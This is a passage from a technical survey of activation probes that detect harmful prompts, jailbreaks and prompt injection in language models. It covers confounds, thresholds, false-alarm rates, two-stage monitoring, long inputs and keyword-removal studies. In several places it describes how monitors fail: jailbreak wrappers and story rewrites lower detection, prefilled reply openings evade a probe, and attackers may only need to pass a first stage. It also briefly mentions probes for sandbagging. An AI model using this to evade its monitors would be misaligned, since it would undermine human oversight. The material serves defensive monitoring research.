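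Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this problem can arise even when the confound's own features predict it perfectly. They also took classifiers that did not use the confound and applied a method that repeatedly finds and removes such directions. A good correction would have left the classifiers' accuracy unchanged. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the confound was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever these words were correlated with contradiction in the data, repeated removal eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

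Removing a single direction can reduce a probe's performance less. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied a probe that distinguishes sensible statistical methods from inappropriate ones in messages that a language model reads. The descriptions of inappropriate methods were shorter, and length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81. Removing the length direction lowered the probe's average AUROC on new subject areas from 0.92 to 0.79, which means that much of the separation did not depend on that direction.

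Pradhan and Goley also removed the direction for the density of technical terms. The average AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.890 on one model but rose from 0.830 to 0.927 on the other. The rise is plausible because inappropriate descriptions had more technical terms in two subject areas and fewer in the third. This cue could therefore mislead a probe trained on one area and tested on another. They caution that related features, such as the number of sentences, may remain.

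After any correction, the researcher should test whether the activations still predict the confound. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* describes such tests for sex and recruitment site. The two-coordinate example shows that, for activations, the researcher should also run this test within each class.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to learn a representation that contains harm but not the confound. The researcher adds a small trainable layer on top of the activations. One classifier predicts harm from this layer's output, and a second, the adversary, predicts the confound. Training adjusts the layer to minimise

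loss on harm − λ × adversary's loss on the confound

where λ sets how strongly to suppress the confound. The method assumes that the confound is gone when the adversary fails, although a better adversary might still find it. It also assumes that the layer can hide the confound without hiding harm. In the imaginary study, anyone who knew which prompts were harmful could guess their length group correctly 80% of the time. Pushing the adversary's accuracy below 80% therefore requires making harm harder to detect.

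In the contradiction task, Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on the negation words. On three other datasets, it produced no significant reduction.

### Seven corrections on one benchmark

Fomin tried seven corrections to improve performance under LODO, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B:

| Correction | Change in points |
|---|---|
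| Adversarial training against the source dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 or −0.1, depending on the version |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to closing the 8.4-point gap between cross-validation and LODO on Llama, though the comparison is rough because the gap is in AUROC and the changes appear to be in accuracy. Fomin found no adversarial training settings that both raised accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds.

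Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks written as emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose attacks arrive in tool output. These opposite changes partly cancel in the average. Removing 16 random directions instead changed the average by only −0.02 points.

This result is unsurprising because, as reported earlier, the dataset directions held much more of the harm probe's weight than random directions did. Removing them therefore changed what the probe could use. The removed information may help the probe on one held-out dataset and mislead it on another. For example, the benchmark's Enron emails are all benign, so a probe may learn to treat email formatting as a sign of safety, and removing that cue would help on LLMail. On InjecAgent, the probe may instead rely on cues that identify other collections of hidden instructions, in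 which case removing them would hurt. Fomin did not test these explanations and does not treat the overlap as proof of a causal link.

The dataset classifier that supplied the directions distinguished all 17 datasets, so it apparently used data from the held-out one too. Someone applying the method to a truly new source could not include that source in the classifier's data.

### Which cues to remove

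Snoek and colleagues point out that whether something is a confound depends on the researcher's goal. Brain size is a legitimate cue for someone who only wants to predict gender, as long as it also differs between men and women outside the study.

Dangerous vocabulary can confound a comparison of harmful and harmless prompts, but it is also partly evidence of harm. A correction that removes everything related to such words therefore also removes part of what makes a request harmful. If the probe's AUROC then falls to 0.5, the researcher can't tell whether the probe had learned only vocabulary or the correction removed the harm signal.

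A reasonable rule is to correct for a cue if it would stop accompanying harm when the detector is in use, and to keep it otherwise:

| Cue | Would it accompany harm in use? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation or a dataset's formatting | No, it comes from how someone compiled the data | Remove it |
| Prompt length | Only for attacks that need a long wrapper | Correct for it, and report the score before and after |
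| Wording of a known attack template | Until attackers change it | Keep it in a filter for that attack, but correct for it before claiming to detect harm |
| Names of weapons or poisons | Often, but harmless questions contain them too | Keep it, and make it as common in the harmless data as in real traffic |

The last row matters because a cue can be real evidence and still look too strong in the data. Suppose 60% of harmful training prompts mention a weapon and 2% of harmless ones do, a ratio of 30. If 10% of harmless prompts in real traffic mention one, the true ratio is 6. Removing the cue would discard useful evidence, but leaving the data unchanged would overstate its strength. With 500 harmless prompts, the researcher can give the ten that mention a weapon a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.92, which brings the weighted share to 10%. Ten prompts are too few to rely on heavily,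 so collecting more harmless questions about weapons would be better.

Removing vocabulary information from the activations can still help a researcher show that a model represents harm beyond vocabulary. The result supports that claim if the probe still works and the words can no longer be recovered from the activations, but the question remains open if the probe fails.

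## Check thresholds, false alarms and longer inputs

Harmful inputs also often make up about half of a test set but only a tiny share of real traffic. Suppose one input in a thousand is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful inputs with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the inputs it flags would be harmful.

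If π is the share of inputs that are harmful, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

On a balanced test set, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its F1 score would be 0.94 there and 0.15 in the traffic above. Even if the detector caught every harmful input in that traffic, the share of correct flags would rise only from 8% to 9%, because nearly all the errors are false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct.

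### Performance at low false-positive rates

The AUROC hardly reflects performance at such low false-positive rates. The part of the ROC curve with rates below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector that catches no harmful inputs at those rates can still have an AUROC of 0.99, the same as the imaginary team's.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study of jailbreak detectors that need little compute, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues plotted detection against the logarithm of the false-positive rate, from 0.1% to 10%, and measured the area under that curve. The logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. They considered detection at a single fixed false-positive rate too noisy a measure.

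Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless inputs. The imaginary team has 100 in its test set. Even if the probe flags none of them, its true false-positive rate could be 3%, since a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 100 harmless inputs. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 independent harmless prompts with no false alarms.

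### When a threshold meets new data

A detector can rank new inputs as well as ever and still fail because their scores are all higher or lower than before. Suppose harmless scores are normally distributed around 0 and harmful ones around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless inputs. If a new application moves every score by the same amount, the results at that threshold are:

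| Change in every score | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 0.04% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 75% | 1% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 95% | 9% | 0.98 |

Kale and Vishwanath tested how well thresholds transfer for their prompt-injection probes. They compared the default of 0.5 with a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and with one that flags 1% in the test application. Setting the last one requires normal traffic from the new application but no examples of attacks. They assumed that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack, and measured detection only on attacks that the agent had obeyed. These are medians over six models:

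| Threshold | Probe | Familiar applications: attacks caught | Flags per million outputs | New applications: attacks caught | Flags per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Standard | 100% | 315,000 | 100% | 290,000 |
| Default of 0.5 | Matched negatives | 99% | 74,000 | 88% | 41,000 |
| Set on training applications | Standard | 79% | 20,000 | 80% | 60,000 |
| Set on training applications | Matched negatives | 95% | 21,000 | 82% | 37,000 |
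| Set on test application | Standard | 86% | 18,000 | 87% | 23,000 |
| Set on test application | Matched negatives | 94% | 31,000 | 74% | 21,000 |

At the default threshold, the standard probe flags almost a third of all tool outputs. If a follow-up check takes one second per flagged output, a million outputs require 88 hours of checking. With a threshold set on the training applications to flag 1% of normal outputs, the standard probe flagged between 2% and 11% of normal outputs in new applications, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on the new application's own traffic reduced this to between 1% and 3%.

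Which probe is better also depends on the threshold. In new applications, the standard probe catches more attacks than the matched probe when each probe's threshold is set from the application's own traffic. Kale and Vishwanath explain that such a strict threshold lies above most of the clean twins, so the standard probe's shortcut does little harm. The detection rates are imprecise because each model obeyed only 48 to 163 of the attacks in familiar applications. On Gemma-4-31B, for example, the matched probe caught 92% of these attacks, with a 95% interval from 59% to 100%.

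Their text-only classifier shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work in a new application. Trained on the matched data, the classifier separated attacks from clean twins in new applications with an AUROC of 0.99. With a threshold from the new application, it caught 87% of the attacks that the agent had obeyed, but with the threshold from the training applications it caught only 38%.

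False alarms also depend on what the harmless traffic contains. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, at the threshold from the training applications, the matched probe's flags in familiar applications would rise from 21,000 to 73,000 per million if half of normal tool outputs included a harmless instruction to a human reader.

Choosing a threshold also means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more attack. For their cyber-attack probes, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. If one input in a thousand is an attack and the rest are ordinary traffic, one missed attack counts as much as roughly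 100 false alarms.

### A cheap probe before a costlier check

A false alarm does less harm if it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In two-stage monitoring, a probe that uses little compute runs on every input and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier.

In the first example, the probe flags 10,890 of a million inputs. Suppose a second check of those inputs confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 855 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 90% of the final flags are right. But the system catches 85.5% of harmful inputs, because the second check rejects 45 that the probe flagged and never receives the 100 that the probe missed. The 90% figure also depends on the second check doing as well on the harmless inputs that the probe flagged as on harmless inputs in general, and the flagged ones may be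 harder to classify.

If the first stage costs c₁ per input, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, then

cost per input = c₁ + f × c₂

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second check and flags 1.09% of inputs, the two stages together use about 1.2% of the compute needed to run the second check on every input. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the best low-compute first stages reduced total compute more than tenfold without much loss of performance. They had not tested the system against attackers who knew about the probe, and such an attacker may only need to get past the first stage.

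*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later ran a system of this kind on real traffic. A linear probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score was a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. Over a month ending on January 1, 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Per million queries, the probe sent 55,000 to the classifier and the system flagged 500 for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

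These traffic figures can't show how many harmful queries got through, because nobody knows how many queries were harmful. The evidence on detection comes from people Anthropic asked to break the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

The probe also improved the final decision, because the probe and the external classifier had less overlap in their errors than two external classifiers did. In their experiments on such combinations, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used the test set to choose the weights, which inflates the results, although equal weights did almost as well. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

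Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The probe classifies inputs that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that such a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, which would require sending Flash no more than about 2% of inputs of typical length. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

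Anthropic's newest figures for initial screening that takes little compute come from a method that doesn't use a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, which prompts the model to write a brief safety assessment. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

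### What happens as a prompt gets longer

A probe can score a single token or combine information from many. This choice may determine the result on long prompts even if it hardly matters on short ones.

Averaging activations across a prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request. For a linear probe, scoring the average activation is the same as averaging the scores of the individual tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a 50-token prompt, the average is (80 − 30)/50 = 1, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.99, so the probe misses it. The probe misses this request in any prompt longer than 100 tokens.

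Maximum pooling, which keeps only the highest token score, raises more false alarms on longer inputs. If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, a 50-token prompt has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and a 10,000-token prompt has a 63% chance. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real increase is probably slower.

A moving average is a compromise between using the highest token score and averaging over the whole prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues updated a running score at each token by averaging it with that token's score, then took the highest value reached. If token scores range from 0 to 1, a single token at 1 among zeros gives 0.5, and four in a row give 0.94. A brief spike raises the result less than a sustained one, and earlier harmless text hardly affects it. This probe performed much better than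 one that used the average over the whole prompt.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but the weights have to sum to one, so a harmful token's share can shrink as the input gets longer. If the probe gives one harmful token 3,000 times the weight of each other token, that token has 75% of the total weight when there are 1,000 others, but 0.3% when there are 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on requests for help with cyber-attacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by whole codebases. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

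| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
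| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

MultiMax uses several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. The windowed design computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It did almost as well as attention trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

Kramár and colleagues set all the probes' thresholds on short prompts. Some of the errors on long prompts may therefore come from a badly placed threshold rather than a failure to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and the error rates alone don't distinguish the two.

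The researchers selected the windowed probe for further experiments after seeing the test results. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, or about 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts.

The imaginary team can check for this problem by adding the same unrelated text, at several lengths, to every harmful and harmless test prompt. It should try the prompt at the start, middle and end of that text, keep the threshold fixed, and report both error rates at each length.

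### Harmful requests inside a wrapper

A probe that reads only the last token avoids averaging, but it depends on what that token's activation still contains. If a wrapper changes this activation from x to x + c, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w · c. A wrapper can therefore make the probe miss a request that is still in the prompt.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained last-token probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested the probes on held-out harmful requests from SorryBench, both plain and inside jailbreak templates, and on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

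| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Wrapped requests caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probes already flag about a quarter to a third of the XSTest prompts. Doda's probes first compress the activation to 64 numbers, which might have discarded the signal. Compressing to 1,024 numbers instead raised detection of wrapped requests by 6 points on Llama and 1 point on Mistral, but lowered it by 8 points on OLMo3.

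Doda then measured how much of the differences between groups of prompts survives the compression. On Llama, the compression keeps 9.0% of the squared length of the plain harmful-minus-harmless direction, but only 3.5% for the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. It would keep about 64/4,096, or 1.6%, for a random direction. The probe therefore receives little of the difference between harmless prompts and the jailbreaks it misses.

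When applied to earlier tokens, the same probes gave high scores at the original harmful request in all 279 missed jailbreaks where Doda could locate it. This is weak evidence that the signal was present earlier and had faded by the last token, because maximum pooling, which uses each prompt's highest token score, flagged every harmless XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so nothing in their training kept scores low at other positions.

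Doda got better results from a model of how activations change over the user's message. It classifies each message by whether its activation sequence is more like those of plain harmful prompts or harmless ones. It caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. However, the harmless test prompts had no jailbreak wrappers, so the model may partly be detecting wrappers or length. Doda treats it as a diagnostic tool and lists length-controlled jailbreaks as future work.

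### Adding an instruction before reading the activation

Another approach is to append the same text to every prompt and read the activation at the text's last token, so the probe always reads at the end of the same words. The text can include a request for the model's judgement. The software can discard the text before the model answers, so the response to the user doesn't change.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested what this text needs to contain. They compared an off-topic fact about the ocean, a request to read the message carefully, and several requests to classify the message, all controlled for length. One classification request used the labels "malicious" and "benign", and another used the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The probes were tested by LODO on nine datasets with malicious prompts, always against the same pool of harmless ones. These are the average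 changes from adding no text, with AUROC in hundredths:

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Off-topic fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| **Share caught at 1% false positives, in points** | | | |
| Read carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
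| Classify as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to classify the message improved the ranking about equally with real and meaningless labels, so the gain can't come from putting words such as "malicious" in the prompt. But asking for a classification based on the message's length lowered Llama's AUROC by 1.6 points.

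The labels did matter at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Llama, the two classification requests had nearly the same AUROC, but at this false-positive rate the request with real labels caught 20 percentage points more malicious prompts than adding nothing, while the one with meaningless labels caught 8 points fewer. David and Fomin caution that this measure is noisy, although the real labels beat the meaningless ones on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

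They also tried probes that pool over all tokens. Added text usually helped these too, but the text often didn't have to ask for a classification. For a MultiMax probe on one Gemma layer, the AUROC was 0.908 with no added text, 0.953 with the off-topic fact about the ocean and 0.954 with the request to classify the message as malicious or benign. Without the off-topic control, the whole improvement could have been mistaken for an effect of asking the model to judge the prompt.

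## What harmful-prompt probes read when the controls are run

Researchers disagree about whether probes for harmful prompts detect harm or just the way people usually word harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues argue in detail that probes detect wording. Some of the best evidence that probes detect harm comes from Tsatsos, whose probes separated safe from unsafe prompts even though both contained the same alarming words.

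These results are compatible. Tsatsos tested what a probe can find in the activations when vocabulary is a poor guide to harm in its training data, whereas Wang and colleagues tested what a probe relies on after the usual training on harmful and everyday prompts. Phrasing is enough to separate those two sets of prompts, so the probe may never learn to use a signal of harm that the activations contain.

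### The collapse on new datasets

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same two collections, accuracy was over 98%. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly scored above 95%.

They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, and tested them on collections that the probes had not seen. The ranges cover all seven models:

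| Harmful training prompts | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly (harmless) flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

Wang and colleagues take this collapse as a sign that the probes had learned superficial patterns. But each test collection contains only one class, so each figure is the share of prompts that score above a fixed threshold. A downward shift in all the scores could produce figures like these without changing how the prompts rank.

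Results at a single threshold put only loose limits on the AUROC. Let T be the share of harmful prompts caught and F the share of harmless prompts flagged. A harmful prompt above the threshold certainly outranks a harmless one below it, and such pairs make up T(1 − F) of the total. The reverse arrangement is certainly wrong and makes up F(1 − T). The other pairs could go either way, so

T(1 − F) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − F(1 − T)

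After training on BeaverTails, the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 29.0% of HarmBench prompts and 14.0% of Dolly prompts. Its AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly could therefore be anything from 0.25 to 0.90.

But a badly placed threshold can't easily explain all the results. In 14 of the 28 combinations of model, training set and harmful test set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of the harmful prompts. If the scores in both collections were normally distributed with the same spread, this would mean that Dolly scored higher on average, and the probe would flag a larger share of Dolly at any threshold.

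Even a reversed ranking, with HarmBench scored below Dolly, could come from the difference in style between the two collections. The probe might give low scores to everything written like HarmBench and still rank harmful requests above harmless ones in that style. Testing this requires harmful and harmless prompts from the same new source.

The collapse also depends on the training data. Doda's last-token probes, trained on a different collection of plain harmful and harmless prompts, caught at least 99.2% of AdvBench and 96.2% of HarmBench on all three models tested. On one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes had caught at most 41.7% and 29.0%. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out results for the same model fall in between. So some signal in Llama's last-token activations does carry over to these two benchmarks, although Doda's probes also raised many false alarms on XSTest, as reported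 earlier.

### Harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts were only 8% to 37% accurate on these harmless rewrites.

How to interpret these figures depends on which label counted as correct for the rewrites. If it was "harmless", an accuracy of 20.6% means that the probe wrongly flagged 79.4% of them as harmful. If it was still "harmful", the probe correctly classified 79.4% of them as harmless, and the experiment supports the opposite conclusion. The paper's wording is inconsistent, since one caption describes accuracy on the rewrites as high and treats this as evidence that the probe relies on structure, although the accuracies beside it are low.

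A follow-up experiment shows that "harmless" was the correct answer for these rewrites. After GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the phrasing typical of harmful prompts, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues explain that the probes now correctly identified the prompts as benign. The probes had therefore flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites as harmful before paraphrasing.

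For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, the shares flagged were:

| | AdvBench phrasing | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4% | 4.0% |

The bottom row is good evidence that phrasing strongly affects the score, because the content is harmless in both cells. The missing cell matters just as much, because it would show whether the probe also responds to harm. Flagging 90% of paraphrased harmful prompts would mean that it does, but if it flagged only about 4% of those too, it would be detecting little besides phrasing.

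The high share of flagged rewrites also doesn't show that the probes can't tell a harmful prompt from its harmless rewrite. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the originals and flags 75.6% of the rewrites, which is close to the result for Gemma-3-4B on AdvBench. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.756) = 2.33 − 0.69 = 1.63

and the AUROC is about 0.88. The rewrites would score well below the originals but mostly above the threshold, because training placed the threshold between AdvBench and Alpaca and included nothing like the rewrites. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probe behaved this way on clean twins, flagging most of them but still tending to rank real attacks higher.

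Wang and colleagues also used principal component analysis to plot the activations in two dimensions, and the rewrites clustered with the harmful originals. The plot shows only the two directions along which the activations vary most. Harm could lie along a direction with less variation, which a probe could use but the plot would not show.

Alarming vocabulary also caused errors. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. This is a clear practical failure, but it was again measured at only one threshold, so it doesn't show whether the probes scored XSTest's unsafe prompts even higher.

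When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench as harmful and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding. However, these four collections are easy to tell apart, and the comparison would be fairer on the rewrites and XSTest, where the probes failed. A LessWrong post, *When Benchmarks Lie Evaluating Malicious Prompt Classifiers*, reports that in every category tested, prompting a Llama model to judge inputs worked worse than classifying its activations.

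### When both classes contain alarming words

Tsatsos tested the probes on XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, holding out one group of related prompts at a time. The probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. For all four models, the probe beat the text classifier on every held-out group.

For a second test, Tsatsos trained each classifier on all of XSTest and applied it to OR-Bench, a benchmark for models that refuse too readily. He used 655 prompts that the benchmark's moderation had judged toxic and 1,319 that sound harmful but that it had judged safe. The text classifier's AUROC was 0.640. In the table, each margin is the probe's lead over the text classifier:

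| Base model | XSTest AUROC | Margin | OR-Bench AUROC | Margin | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.149 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.179 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.171 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.203 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The XSTest margins are strong evidence that the probes used more than spelling and word frequency, but weaker evidence that they used the meaning of each request as a whole. Similar words tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe could outperform a text classifier just by detecting mentions of human victims, regardless of the rest of the request. Averaged token embeddings or a sentence encoder would be a stronger baseline.

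On OR-Bench, most of the advantage disappeared for two of the four models. For Llama, the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped. The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless prompts, and 59% to 81% of the toxic ones. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. The higher rate for toxic prompts than for alarming but harmless ones suggests that the probes respond to something else too, unless the toxic prompts also sound more alarming.

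The study also shows that detection rates at a fixed threshold can mislead. Thresholds that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The probe that caught 34%, on Qwen2.5-32B, had an AUROC of 0.840 on OR-Bench, but its drop in detection rate alone might have suggested that it had learned nothing general. Overfitting may explain part of the drop, since a probe tends to give extreme scores to its training prompts, and a threshold based on those scores would be too strict for new prompts.

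The same thing happened when the probes were applied, unchanged, to distilled versions of the models. Their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, but the share of harmless prompts that sound alarming that they flagged rose to between 38% and 68%.

### Other comparisons with text

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found that probes had a larger advantage over a text classifier on outside data. Their original experiments had two of the flaws discussed earlier. The numbers attached to test items correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in the training and test data. They corrected both flaws in a second study, then tested the trained probes on prompts from a separate source with its own labels. The probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a TF-IDF classifier. Li and colleagues caution that near-duplicates and cues to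 the source may remain. A stronger text classifier might also narrow the gap.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) contains evidence both for and against the view that probes rely on keywords. Probes that monitor a prompt token by token often raised false alarms on harmless questions containing sensitive biological terms. But probes trained on a base model also worked on versions fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers, with AUROCs of up to 0.9885. Those probes can't have relied on the original spelling, but they might still have relied on keywords, because a model that has learned a cipher may recover the alarming words internally.

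Sandoval and Topcu (2026, *Regime-Conditional Verification*) trained probes on the internal states of safety classifiers to predict when the classifiers were wrong. In all twelve comparisons, a TF-IDF classifier caught fewer of the unsafe items that the safety classifier had missed than the probes did. They contrast this with the strong n-gram results of Wang and colleagues, but the task is different. A safety classifier has presumably already caught most items with obviously dangerous wording, so word counts probably help least with the items it misses.

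### When removing keywords reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports what looks like the most dramatic evidence that probes count keywords. The AUROC of several models' probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after words that strongly predicted the label were removed.

A probe left with no information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that harmless prompts scored higher than harmful ones in more than 90% of pairs, so reversing the scores would give a detector with an AUROC above 0.90. Li and colleagues attacked their own probes by making small changes directly to the activations, which pushed the AUROC almost to zero. They likewise describe this result as a reversed ranking rather than erased information.

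Removing words can introduce a new difference between the classes. Suppose a probe's score is

s = 3 × (number of alarming words) + 0.1 × (number of words)

Every prompt has 12 words, of which three are alarming in the harmful prompts and none are in the harmless ones. The harmful prompts score 10.2 and the harmless ones 1.2, so the AUROC is 1. Deleting the alarming words leaves the harmful prompts with nine words and a score of 0.9. Every harmless prompt now scores higher, so the AUROC is 0. The probe barely depends on length, but length is the only difference left. Replacing each alarming word with a neutral one would have made all the scores equal and given an AUROC of 0.5.

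Deletion can also leave broken grammar or an unfinished question, which may shift a probe's output toward either class. A study that removes keywords should therefore delete the same number of words from the harmless prompts, or replace words instead of deleting them. It should also train a new probe on the edited prompts to test whether they still contain information that separates the classes.

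The labels may need changing too. "How to build a bomb" without its last word is no longer a harmful request, so a perfect harm detector would also stop flagging it. If the edit makes every harmful prompt harmless, that detector's AUROC against the original labels should fall to about 0.5.

The fall from 1.0 shows that the probes' scores depended heavily on the removed words, but the activations may still have contained other information about harm.

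*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a similar study of probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), found scores closer to the chance level that a loss of information would produce. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. For models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation.

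### Replacing the request with filler

Another test replaces a harmful request with harmless filler and leaves the surrounding text unchanged. If the probe still flags the prompt, that text was enough to trigger it.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, ran a version of this test on attacks in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Sure, here's how to". The probe read activations as the model continued from those words. In ten attacks that the probe had missed, Mitra replaced the harmful request with filler but kept the opening of the reply. The probe fired on nine of the ten altered attacks, which Mitra took as a sign that it was responding to the opening rather than the request.

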